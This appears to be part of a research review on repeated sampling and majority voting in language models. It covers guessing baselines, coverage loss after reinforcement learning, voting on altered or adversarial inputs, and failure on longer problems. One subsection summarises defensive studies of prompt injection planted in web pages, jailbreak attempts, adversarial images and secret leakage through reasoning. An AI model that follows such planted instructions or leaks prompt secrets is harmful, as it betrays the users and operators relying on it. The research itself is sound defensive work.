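Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so enough guesses will eventually include the right one, and that 57% may partly reflect guessing rather than hidden mathematical ability. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of guessing with a baseline that ignores the question and, given n attempts, submits the n most frequent answers in the dataset's training portion. They compared it with up to 1,000 model samples on the 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues had used, and on 128 factual questions about people, places and other entities. They also tried a mixture that takes a few samples from the model and fills the remaining attempts with common answers.

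Every Pythia model did worse than the baseline on MATH. Yona and colleagues then read ten solutions with correct final answers from the largest model, Pythia-12B, and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine.

Stronger models did beat guessing, but mostly because of their first few samples. With 1,000 attempts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97% of the MATH problems, while guessing common answers covered 73%. Ten model samples followed by 990 common answers covered 91%, so the first ten samples accounted for 18 of the model's 24-point lead over guessing. On the factual questions, common answers overtook the model's samples when the number of attempts was large, because some types of question have few possible answers.

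The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, since the baseline never repeats an answer and a model often does. Correct answers from better models also tend to come with sound reasoning. Brown and colleagues graded 105 GSM8K solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached the right answer. They judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of them, including most of those on problems the model rarely solved.

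Guessing can hide a complete loss of ability under distribution shift. If a shift reduces a model to picking at random among four options, its coverage with 10 samples is still 94%. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its coverage curves for this reason. Yona and colleagues suggest reporting the share of the headroom above guessing that the model captures, (C − G)/(1 − G), where C is the model's coverage and G is that of guessing. Comparing results across a shift requires G for both test sets, since their common answers may differ. Programs and formal proofs largely avoid the problem because passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard.

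### What post-training does to coverage

Developers train a base model on large amounts of text, then train it further in a stage called post-training. A common method is reinforcement learning with automatic checking, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its correct solutions more likely. This usually raises single-sample accuracy, but coverage, the chance that at least one of many samples is correct, can fall.

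Suppose post-training raises p from 50% to 70% on one problem and lowers it from 1% to 0.1% on another. Average single-sample accuracy rises from 25.5% to 35%. With 100 samples, the first problem is almost certain to be solved either way, but the chance of solving the second drops from 63% to 10%, so average coverage falls from 82% to 55%. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that, with n samples, a small change in p changes coverage by about n(1 − p)^(n−1) times as much. Every problem therefore has the same weight at n = 1, but at large n almost all the weight is on problems with small p.

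Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) first showed the effect on a large scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Across mathematics, programming and questions about images, models trained by reinforcement learning scored higher with one sample, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. With 128 samples on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the base version of a model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than the trained version.

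Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the loss to problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Training in this experiment drew eight attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, leaving no correct answer to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems concentrate the model on its usual approaches, and the rare correct one can disappear. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, training raised the single-sample accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 10.2% to 25.1%, while coverage at 256 samples fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. The gain from drawing 256 samples shrank from 59 points to 43, almost entirely because single-sample accuracy rose.

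Zhou reports a 39-point drop in coverage on the rarely solved problems alone. That figure needs some caution because the paper counts 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 across all groups, and doesn't explain the difference. Keeping the model close to its base version on problems where the base model had failed all eight attempts raised coverage at 256 samples to 73.0%, which supports the explanation.

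Other work from 2026 shows that the loss isn't inevitable:

- Ge and colleagues trained small models to imitate stronger ones on the small models' own attempts. Single-sample accuracy rose in all eight pairings. Coverage at the largest budget fell in three of the four mathematics pairings but rose in all four pairings for programming and factual questions. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students, one model gained 7.8 points with one sample and lost 16.7 with 1,024.
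- Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found the same loss when models learned by copying worked solutions. It appeared when the solutions chose one of several plausible routes without showing why, and went away when the same solutions ran backwards from the goal, which left nothing to choose. Forcing more variety in the opening words recovered part of the lost coverage, so the model had not entirely forgotten the other routes.
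- Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, replaced reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, which make random changes to a model's weights and move towards those that score well. This raised both single-sample accuracy and coverage, up to the 128 samples they report.

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how they run the base model. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), reinforcement learning lowered coverage at 256 samples from 51.2% to 48.3% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but not for one with 4 billion. The length limit cut off 21.6% of the larger model's answers before training and only 1.2% after, so the base model's measured coverage was probably too low.

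Most of these studies test models on the kind of problem they trained on. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school word problems and also tested it on MATH. Reinforcement learning improved single-sample accuracy on the easiest MATH problems by about 3 points. On the hardest ones, none of their training methods beat the starting model at any number of samples up to 16. One method, fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct solutions, lowered coverage on these problems by about 3 points with up to four samples.

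Training can also extend coverage to unfamiliar problems if it includes some that the model can just about solve. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories, so they knew which problems were new. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses. On problems as complex as those in pre-training, reinforcement learning raised single-sample accuracy but not coverage at 128 samples. On more complex problems, it raised coverage if the training problems were only slightly beyond what the model had seen. Reinforcement learning also carried the skill over to a new setting, such as from zoos to schools, when simple examples from the new setting had made up at least 1% of the pre-training data, but not when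 they had made up 0.1% or less.

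## Does sampling help when the prompt or the input has been altered?

Voting over repeated samples usually raises a model's accuracy on altered prompts and questions, though the altered versions generally stay harder than the originals. Voting helps most when an alteration causes mistakes that differ from sample to sample, and least when it causes the same mistake repeatedly. There is little direct evidence on inputs altered by an adversary, because researchers have mostly tested longer reasoning instead of voting.

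### Flawed examples in the prompt

Wang and colleagues ran an early test of voting with altered prompts as part of a 2022 study of four language model families: Google's UL2, LaMDA and PaLM, and OpenAI's GPT-3. Each vote used 40 samples, and they averaged the scores over ten repetitions. Each prompt began with a few worked examples (eight for arithmetic) that showed the model how to reason step by step.

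The altered prompt had random numbers in its examples' reasoning, and only the final answers were left correct. In one example, a car park had 7 cars, 6 more arrived, and the total was 5. The table gives the accuracy of the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model on GSM8K.

| Worked examples | One greedy answer | Vote over 40 samples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 points |
| Flawed | 14.9% | 23.4% | 8.5 points |

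Voting with flawed examples in the prompt was more accurate than a single answer with correct ones. Voting helped even more when the examples were correct, which widened the gap between the two prompts from 2.2 points to 4.3. This result comes from one model on one dataset, and a change of 2 points could be partly chance.

When the examples were left out of the prompt, voting narrowed the gap instead. It raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.0% to 69.2% without examples and from 56.5% to 74.4% with them, so the gap between the two prompts shrank from 13.5 points to 5.2.

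*Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on addition in base 9, where 5 + 5 is written 11, and varied the number of false steps in the prompt. The prompt contained three worked examples, each with eight correct steps and up to six false ones, such as "5 + 5 = 10". The single samples and the votes in the table both used temperature 1.

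| False steps per example | One sample | Vote | Gain | One answer at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 61.5% | 15.1 points | 61.0% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 32.7% | 9.5 points | 29.7% |
| 4 | 10.1% | 15.3% | 5.2 points | not reported |
| 6 | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.5 points | 5.0% |

The gain from voting shrinks steadily as the flaws increase. But compared with a single answer at temperature 0 (last column), voting adds only 0.5 points with correct examples, 3.0 with two false steps and 2.5 with six. Much of the apparent gain therefore comes from making up for the harm done by a high temperature.

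Even so, voting could not repair the worst prompts. GPT-3.5 solved 7.2% of the sums without examples, so it depended heavily on the examples for its method, and six false steps in them lowered its accuracy below that. Extra samples then probably repeated the false method. The same study also included questions about family relations, which the model answered correctly 40% of the time without examples. On these questions, voting added 6.3 points with correct examples and between 8.0 and 11.3 with flawed ones. Voting seems to compensate better for bad examples when the model already knows how to do the task.

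### Irrelevant sentences and new numbers

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested voting directly on altered questions. They made many versions of 100 school word problems, adding one irrelevant sentence to each version. A problem about fairground tickets, for instance, might mention how far a neighbour rides to the bus station. They gave 4,000 of the altered problems to OpenAI's code-davinci-002 and compared a greedy answer with a vote over 20 samples. Each cell below gives the figure for the greedy answer first, then the figure for the vote.

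| How the prompt asks for a solution | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence | Problems solved in every altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, after an example | 95% → 96% | 72.4% → 88.1% | 6% → 30% |
| Split into smaller questions | 94% → 99% | 77.5% → 93.4% | 18% → 45% |
| As a computer program | 83% → 91% | 54.4% → 74.6% | 5% → 13% |
| Step by step, without an example | 44% → 76% | 29.0% → 64.3% | 1% → 1% |

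Voting raised scores by more points on the altered problems than on the originals with all four prompts. With the first prompt, the gap between the two sets narrowed from 22.6 points to 7.9. With three of the four prompts, however, voting achieved a larger share of the points it could still gain on the original problems. The original scores are also somewhat inflated, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved.

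The last column is a stricter test because a problem counts only if the model solved all of its roughly 40 versions. If errors fell at random, a model with 88.1% accuracy would solve every version of fewer than 1% of problems. The model did so for 30%, so the remaining errors were concentrated on certain problems. On those, some irrelevant sentences had probably changed the model's most common answer, which more samples would not correct.

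Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information also raised accuracy, from 72.4% to 77.8%. Voting raised it about three times as much but required 20 samples.

Irrelevant context affects newer models less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered 100 GSM8K problems in seven ways, at increasing strengths. Of the models it tested, only gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had its accuracy collapse when irrelevant context was added. For the others, voting has fewer errors of this kind to correct.

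Changing the numbers in a question also lowers accuracy less than early results suggested. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems into templates and used them to generate 50 new sets of problems. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new sets, which suggested that they had partly memorised the originals. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison and found a statistically significant difference in 40% of the models it tested. Neither study measured voting, so we can only infer that it should help about equally on both versions if a model loses little accuracy when the numbers change.

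*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did include voting. Annotators made two edited versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems, a simple one that the original method still solved and a hard one in which a small edit made that method fail. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the simple versions and 78.5% of the hard ones. The paper plots coverage and voting accuracy for three models, with up to 64 samples, but gives no figures for the gains.

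Memorised answers could win a vote if models often gave the original problem's answer to the edited version. Such answers made up at most 8% of any model's errors on the simple versions and 16% on the hard ones. One original problem is to find the probability that three speakers, chosen at random from ten people at a round table, sit side by side. The edited version also requires their speaking order to match their seating, which changes the answer from 1/12 to 1/36.

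Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this edited problem in 10 of 20 attempts. In 3 of the 10 wrong attempts, it treated the problem as if it were the original. No other wrong answer could have appeared more than 7 times, so a vote over all 20 attempts would have returned the correct answer.

### Solutions written in an unusual way

The largest losses from voting on altered inputs appear in *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026), which asked three open models to check worked solutions to simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. Some solutions followed the usual steps, while others took a valid detour, such as doubling both sides first. The table shows how often each model judged the final answer correctly with a single deterministic response and with a vote over seven samples at temperature 0.3.

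| Model | Usual steps | Unusual steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 97.7% → 85.8% | 76.3% → 32.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6% → 86.9% | 71.7% → 34.4% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 96.5% → 65.6% | 67.9% → 25.0% |

Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting reinforces a wrong habit, in this case treating unfamiliar steps as errors. Voting can do this in theory, but it cannot explain the whole drop in accuracy. With two possible verdicts and seven independent samples, a majority vote that is right 32% of the time implies an average single-sample accuracy of at most about 46%. GPT-OSS scored 76.3% with its deterministic answer, so at least 30 of the 44 lost points must come from the switch to random sampling or from some other difference between the runs. The study does not report single-sample accuracy at temperature 0.3, which would have separated these effects.

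On the harder task of finding the first wrong step, voting raised GPT-OSS's score from 24.1% to 35.1% for solutions with unusual steps, but the voted answer rarely identified a wrong step correctly. It was nearly always "no error", an answer that would have scored 33.3% if given every time, because a third of the solutions contained no error. Voting found the wrong step in 6.9% of the solutions with a wrong final answer and in 3.0% of those where an error in the middle still led to the right answer.

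The results were better after Mazdarani and Toxtli trained the models on solutions of both kinds. Voting then raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy at finding the first wrong step in unusual solutions from 44.9% to 81.7%. However, training had made the unusual steps familiar, so this no longer tests out-of-distribution inputs. The benefit also varied, and voting still lowered the trained GPT-OSS's accuracy on final answers from 73.3% to 63.9%.

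### Inputs altered by an adversary

An adversary may alter an input, for example by planting an instruction in a web page that an AI assistant will read. In most research on using extra computation as a defence, the model reasons for longer in a single attempt.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning helped o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI, resist attacks. Some tasks had a clear rule, such as answering a question from a web page without obeying instructions planted in it. On many of these, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning did not reliably help when the rule was ambiguous, as with requests for information that has both harmful and harmless uses. In a separate test, forty people tried to make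 o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest.

Altered images were harder to resist. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zaremba and colleagues tested such images on a version of o1 that can process pictures. The images fooled the model 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested.

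Longer reasoning helps open models too. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied the reasoning length of 12 such models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and about 75% with the longest. It also got better at keeping secrets contained in its prompt. As in the OpenAI tests, longer reasoning brought no clear gain against openly harmful requests.

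The important exception is when attackers can read the model's reasoning. A model may write down a secret while reasoning, even if it leaves the secret out of its answer. Longer reasoning gives it more chances to write the secret down, just as extra samples give it more chances to answer correctly. When Wu and colleagues checked R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning for leaked secrets, the share of cases without a leak fell by roughly 60% as the reasoning grew longer.

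Hiding a model's reasoning does not remove the problem if the model can use software tools while it reasons. In a simulation of this setup, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls every time with 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87% of the time with 8,000.

### Closeness to the training data

McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps more when the components of an altered input are closer to the model's training data, which would explain the weak results on images. If a model cannot make sense of an altered image, it has little to reason about, so reasoning for longer doesn't help much. Developers can bring such images closer to the training data by training the model on altered inputs, a method called adversarial training.

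To test the hypothesis, they compared three related models that had received different amounts of adversarial training. The models classified 200 images in their original and altered forms, choosing among 30 labels. The first number in each cell is for an immediate answer and the second for an answer after step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Initial robustness | Original images | Altered images | Gain on altered images |
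|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | Low | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% | 6.5 points |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Medium | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% | 9.5 points |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | High | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% | 11.0 points |

The gain on altered images rises with initial robustness, as the hypothesis predicts. For LLaVA, reasoning helped twice as much on the original images as on the altered ones, while for the other two models it helped about equally on both. But the gains differ little between models, at 13, 19 and 22 extra correct answers on 200 images. McDonald and colleagues tested whether each gain was significant, but not whether the gains differed from one another.

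Larger model size did not make up for a lack of adversarial training. On altered images, reasoning added 0.5 points for a Llama model with 90 billion parameters and 5.0 points for a Qwen model with 72 billion. Neither gain was statistically significant. These models had to choose among 1,000 labels, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the table.

A second experiment used more instructions instead of more reasoning. McDonald and colleagues told the models to trust a written description over the image, repeated that description up to five times, and counted the steps an automated attack needed to succeed. With large alterations, including the description five times instead of leaving it out raised the average from 25 steps to 63 for the most robust model, but only from 6 to 7 for the least robust. The model with medium robustness benefited more when the attack was limited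 to smaller alterations, which kept the images closer to ordinary ones. Its average rose from 19 steps to 27, compared with 7 to 9 under large alterations.

This is reasonably good support, because the benefit grew both when training moved closer to the altered inputs and when the inputs moved closer to the training data. But adversarial training may change a model in other ways, and the experiments did not directly measure how far the inputs were from the training data.

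### From longer reasoning to voting

The adversarial studies by Zaremba, Wu and McDonald and their colleagues varied the length of reasoning or the number of repeated instructions, but not the number of samples combined into an answer. Wu and colleagues describe the effect of voting and best-of-n on robustness as "largely unexplored". The closeness hypothesis may extend to voting, since a model that misreads an altered image may do so in every sample, but these experiments did not test whether it does.

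Whether voting would help depends on how often an attack succeeds on each input, which an average does not show. The 39% success rate on altered images could mean that every image fools the model 39% of the time, and a vote over 25 samples would then reduce attack success to about 13% or less. But if 39% of the images fool the model every time, voting would change nothing. Zaremba and colleagues drew several samples per prompt to estimate success rates, so their results for individual prompts would help distinguish these cases.

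Voting also protects only the final answer. If a model can send emails or change files while it works, a single compromised sample can do harm even if the others outvote it. With a 1% risk per sample, the chance of at least one such failure in 25 samples is 22%. A defender would need to block those actions until after the vote.

In randomized smoothing, a defender adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a vote among an image classifier's answers. This method comes with a mathematical guarantee, but only against alterations up to a certain size. Zaremba and colleagues point out that defenders must choose the noise with the possible attacks in mind, whereas longer reasoning requires no knowledge of the attacks.

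*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves a simpler result for a committee with an odd number of models. If more than half of the models each give the same correct answer to every altered version of an input within some range, the committee's majority vote is also correct throughout that range. For repeated samples from one model, the corresponding condition is that the model's probability of giving the correct answer is above one half on every altered version. A majority vote over many samples would then almost always be right, but checking the condition for every possible rewording of a question is rarely feasible.

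*Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* gives some idea of how random perturbation works on text, because it tested a method that randomly perturbs the prompt before sampling. On base-9 addition, this method scored higher than an ordinary vote when each example in the prompt contained six false steps (12.4% against 7.5%), but much lower when the examples were correct (37.4% against 61.5%).

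## Why do the gains fade on longer, harder and recombined problems?

A longer problem has more steps to get right, so correct samples are rarer and finding one takes many more attempts. Models also tend to make more mistakes per step on problems longer than those they trained on. Extra samples help least when a problem needs a combination of skills, or a method, that the model almost never produces.

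### Four letters instead of two

In 2022, Wang and colleagues ran what seems to be the first explicit test of voting on OOD problems. One task was to join the last letters of words, and the other was to work out whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips. The examples in the prompt had two letters or two flips, and the test problems had four. Each cell gives the accuracy of one greedy answer, followed by the accuracy of a vote over 40 samples.

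| Model | Four letters | Four flips |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 0.0% → 0.0% | 50.4% → 50.5% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 8.2% → 8.2% | 72.4% → 73.5% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 7.8% → 10.0% | 71.4% → 75.9% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 65.8% → 70.8% | 88.2% → 91.2% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 70.4% → 73.4% | 99.0% → 99.5% |

Voting added at most 5 points on the four-letter problems. PaLM's 5.0-point gain closed 15% of its gap to a perfect score, compared with 41% on the school word problems of GSM8K. The tasks differ in many ways, but the smaller share suggests that PaLM repeated more of its mistakes from sample to sample on the letter problems.

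LaMDA's result supports the same conclusion. If LaMDA had an 8.2% chance of solving each four-letter problem and otherwise made random errors, 40 samples would have contained about three copies of the correct answer, which would often have been enough to win the vote. Since voting didn't improve accuracy, LaMDA probably solved a few problems consistently and repeated the same wrong answers on the rest.

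The table can't show whether the shift reduced the benefit of voting. According to Wang and colleagues, PaLM and GPT-3 could already reach perfect accuracy on problems with two letters or flips, so voting couldn't raise their accuracy on those problems.

### How step errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. At p = 99%, this is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to calculate that the success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For s = 50%, that is 69 steps at p = 99% and 693 at p = 99.9%. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can therefore handle tasks ten times as long.

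Extra samples extend the solvable length much more slowly. With n samples, coverage on a problem of t steps is 1 − (1 − pᵗ)ⁿ, where p is the per-step accuracy. At p = 99%, coverage falls to 50% at 69 steps with one sample, 269 with 10, 495 with 100 and 724 with 1,000. Each tenfold increase in samples adds between 200 and 230 steps.

*GSM-Infinite* (2025) found this pattern in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on computer-generated word problems that can have any number of arithmetic operations. Repeated sampling helped most on problems with few operations and less as the number of operations grew. The area under the curve of score against number of operations rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. The compounding formula predicts this, because the area under its coverage curve is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (−ln p), and the sum in brackets grows like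 ln n.

Accuracy also falls with problem size in roughly the way the formula predicts. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fitted an exponential decay to the accuracy of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, a family of open reasoning models. On addition problems, accuracy fell by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each increase of 26 in problem size for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and with each increase of 364 for the 70-billion-parameter model. If accuracy decays all the way to zero and problems of the same size are equally hard, the large model succeeds half the time at size 252. The small model would need about 9,700 samples and a perfect scorer to do as well.

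Compounding errors alone do not stop a vote from working. With 500 steps at p = 99%, only 0.66% of samples are correct, but a sample that slips only at one particular step is about a hundred times rarer. If different slips lead to different answers, 1,000 samples would contain about seven copies of the correct answer and seldom more than two of any wrong one.

Many models' error rates rise as a task goes on, so the formula, which assumes a constant rate, overestimates their reliability. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still error-free.

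To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier answers that the model could see. The more wrong totals they inserted, the more mistakes the model made on turn 100. Larger models showed this effect too, though Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. This is an argument for independent samples, because each new attempt starts without the previous one's mistakes.

### When coverage falls to zero

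The OMEGA benchmark is the best-known test of coverage on increasingly complex problems. Sun and colleagues raised the complexity of its problems level by level, for example by adding letters to a counting problem or rows to a matrix. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, four leading models of early 2025. With one sample per problem and 100 problems per level, accuracy fell from near 100% towards zero as complexity rose.

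They then increased the number of samples from 1 to 32 on one family of problems with six levels. Coverage approached 100% at the low levels, rose less at the higher ones and stayed at zero at level 6.

The paper is inconsistent about two details of this test. Its text describes the problems as "letter distribution", which means counting the ways to put a set of letters into identical boxes, but the graph's caption names a geometry task. The text is probably right, because its level-6 example has 14 letters and five boxes. The text also gives the limit as 64 samples in one place and 32 in another.

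Sun and colleagues speculate that taking more than 64 samples would not have helped. The data only partly support this. A model that fails all 64 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate as high as 4.6% on it (the upper limit at 95% confidence). After 32 failures in 32 attempts, the limit is 8.9%. Pooling the problems gives a tighter limit on the average success rate. If the test used 100 problems at level 6 with 32 samples each, as the accuracy test's design suggests, 3,200 failures put that average below about 0.09%. But a model that solved every problem 0.09% of the time would still reach 61% coverage with 1,000 samples.

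Compounding errors alone could produce a similar collapse. Sun and colleagues wrote a short program that solves the letter problems by search and counted its steps at each level. The table shows the coverage of an imaginary model that follows the same procedure and gets 99.5% of the steps right.

| Level | Average steps | 1 sample | 32 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
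| 2 | 65 | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 180 | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 444 | 11% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 | 702 | 3% | 62% | 100% |
| 6 | 1,284 | 0.2% | 5% | 80% |

With 32 samples, this model gains 9 points at level 1, 87 at level 4 and 5 at level 6. Level 6 is harder for it only because the problems take more steps, yet a test with 32 samples would make the level look almost impossible. Sun and colleagues connect the failure to "fundamental limits of transformers", the type of network behind these models, but a curve that stops at 32 or 64 samples can't establish such a limit.

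But real models don't always follow the procedure. Sun and colleagues had o4-mini label each step in DeepSeek-R1's wrong solutions to matrix-rank problems, which ask how many rows of a matrix are independent. Calculation took up about 65% of the text at level 1 and less than 40% at level 7, while guesses about the answer became more common. The calculations R1 did carry out were more accurate at the higher levels, so its failures there came partly from abandoning the calculation. If R1 does this in nearly every sample, drawing more samples will mostly add guesses.

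Newer models also soon overtook the ones that scored zero at level 6. Sinha and colleagues measured how many dictionary look-ups and additions a model could complete in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 completed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed 2,176. At a constant error rate, GPT-5's result means one mistake in nearly 10,000 steps. Adding numbers is simpler than searching through arrangements of letters, but 2,176 steps is well above the average of 1,284 at level 6. A current model might solve many level 6 problems in one attempt.

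### Models whose training data is known

Nobody outside the companies that trained the models knows how closely the training data resembled the OMEGA problems. Zhang and colleagues did know what data their own small models had trained on, which was only arithmetic stories with 2 to 10 operations.

With 128 samples, coverage was close to 100% on new problems with 2 to 10 operations, lower but above zero with 11 to 14, and near zero with 15 to 20. This is direct evidence that the same number of samples can help a great deal on problems of familiar length and hardly at all on longer ones. The exact boundaries mean little, because Zhang and colleagues chose the three ranges to match the model's abilities.

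Coverage drops too steeply to be explained by errors compounding at a constant rate per operation. If coverage was 95% at 10 operations and all problems of that length were equally hard, each sample succeeded about 2.3% of the time, which implies a 69% success rate per operation. At that rate, coverage would still be 36% at 15 operations and 7% at 20. Differences in difficulty between problems would make the predicted drop more gradual. The model must therefore have made more mistakes per operation once problems exceeded the length it had trained on.

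Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised coverage on problems beyond the original range by up to 42 points. When the training problems had 17 to 20 operations, the model's rewards barely rose, probably because correct attempts were too rare to reinforce.

The original training data also mattered. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harder problems, those with 7 to 10 operations, in that data, then applied the same reinforcement learning each time. The reinforcement learning helped most when the share was modest. At 20%, it raised coverage on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. Models trained on a larger share started out better and gained less.

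The model also needed some training in a new story setting to carry the skill over to it. In one experiment, simple examples from the new setting made up 1% of the original training data. Reinforcement learning hardly improved coverage in that setting when at most 1% of the reinforcement learning problems came from it, but raised coverage by over 76 points when 10% did.

### New combinations and new methods

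In separate experiments, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 OMEGA problems at a time. These training problems are known, but the model's earlier training data is not. The researchers measured accuracy without varying the number of samples, so the results only suggest where sampling might help.

Some of the improvement carried over when the test problems were simply more complex. Training on levels 1 and 2 of a logic puzzle raised accuracy by 61 points on new puzzles at those levels and by 53 points at level 3. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Accuracy on finding common divisors rose from 6% to 10% at level 3 but stayed at 3% at level 5 even after training on levels 1 to 4.

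Combining skills was harder. After the model had practised two skills separately, Sun and colleagues tested it on problems that required both. Accuracy on the separate skills often passed 69%, but accuracy on the combined problems usually rose by a few points at most. The best result came from combining polygon rotation with letter-pattern matching, where accuracy rose from 5% to 20%. Accuracy did not improve on problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots.

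Results were worst on problems that needed a new method, and accuracy on most of them stayed near zero. In one test, the model must find the rank of a matrix of any size whose entries alternate between 1 and 0 like a chessboard. The usual row-by-row elimination is unnecessary because the matrix has only two distinct rows. Training on ordinary matrices raised accuracy on ordinary matrices by 56 points but lowered it on problems like the chessboard from 70% to 40%. The test had at most 50 problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If training taught the model to use elimination everywhere, a vote would probably make the loss larger.

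Some later studies trained models on combined problems, which gives indirect evidence about coverage, because reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to work. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the model had to solve several small algebra problems in sequence, using each result in the next. Training on chains of three to five problems worked well if the model had first been trained on examples with two. Without those examples, the same training brought no improvement, although the model could solve the individual problems. It probably almost never completed a chain correctly, so drawing more samples at test time would probably have helped little.

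The evidence on this point conflicts. *Select and Improve* notes that earlier work had used reinforcement learning to teach a model to combine skills it knew only separately. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same 24 text-editing operations as that earlier work, nested to various depths. Across those depths, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning gave substantially higher accuracy than fine-tuning alone. Whether a model can discover how to combine its skills may depend on the task and on how often the model happens to succeed at first.

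A model that can combine steps may still fail on much longer combinations. *Composition Collapse* (2026) trained a model on chains of two and four steps, which raised accuracy by 20 points on six-step chains but only 7 on eight-step chains. Adding six-step chains to the training raised accuracy by another 7 points at six steps but did not improve it at eight. Training on eight-step chains closed most of the remaining gap at that length. The eight-step failures therefore came from a lack of training at that length rather than a fixed limit of the architecture, which weakens the case for reading OMEGA's level 6 as such a limit.

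### One long run or many short ones

On long tasks, extra computation often helps more when it extends a single attempt than when it is spread across separate ones. Sinha and colleagues compared the two on the running-total task with Gemma3-12B, an open model from Google. They first had the model reason before each answer. They then had it answer immediately, but drew several answers on each turn and took a majority vote, using about as many tokens as the reasoning had. Voting improved results only marginally, far less than reasoning did.

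Voting on each turn should remove most random errors, so the small gain suggests that the samples tended to contain the same mistake. The samples also shared a record of earlier answers, including any wrong totals. Voting over complete, separate runs would avoid that shared record and might work better.

*EdgeBench* (2026), which tests how models learn from working in realistic environments, found that a continuous run that kept its earlier work did better than independent attempts with the same total budget. In one task, an early working version of a program made later repairs possible. Each independent attempt would have had to build that version again.

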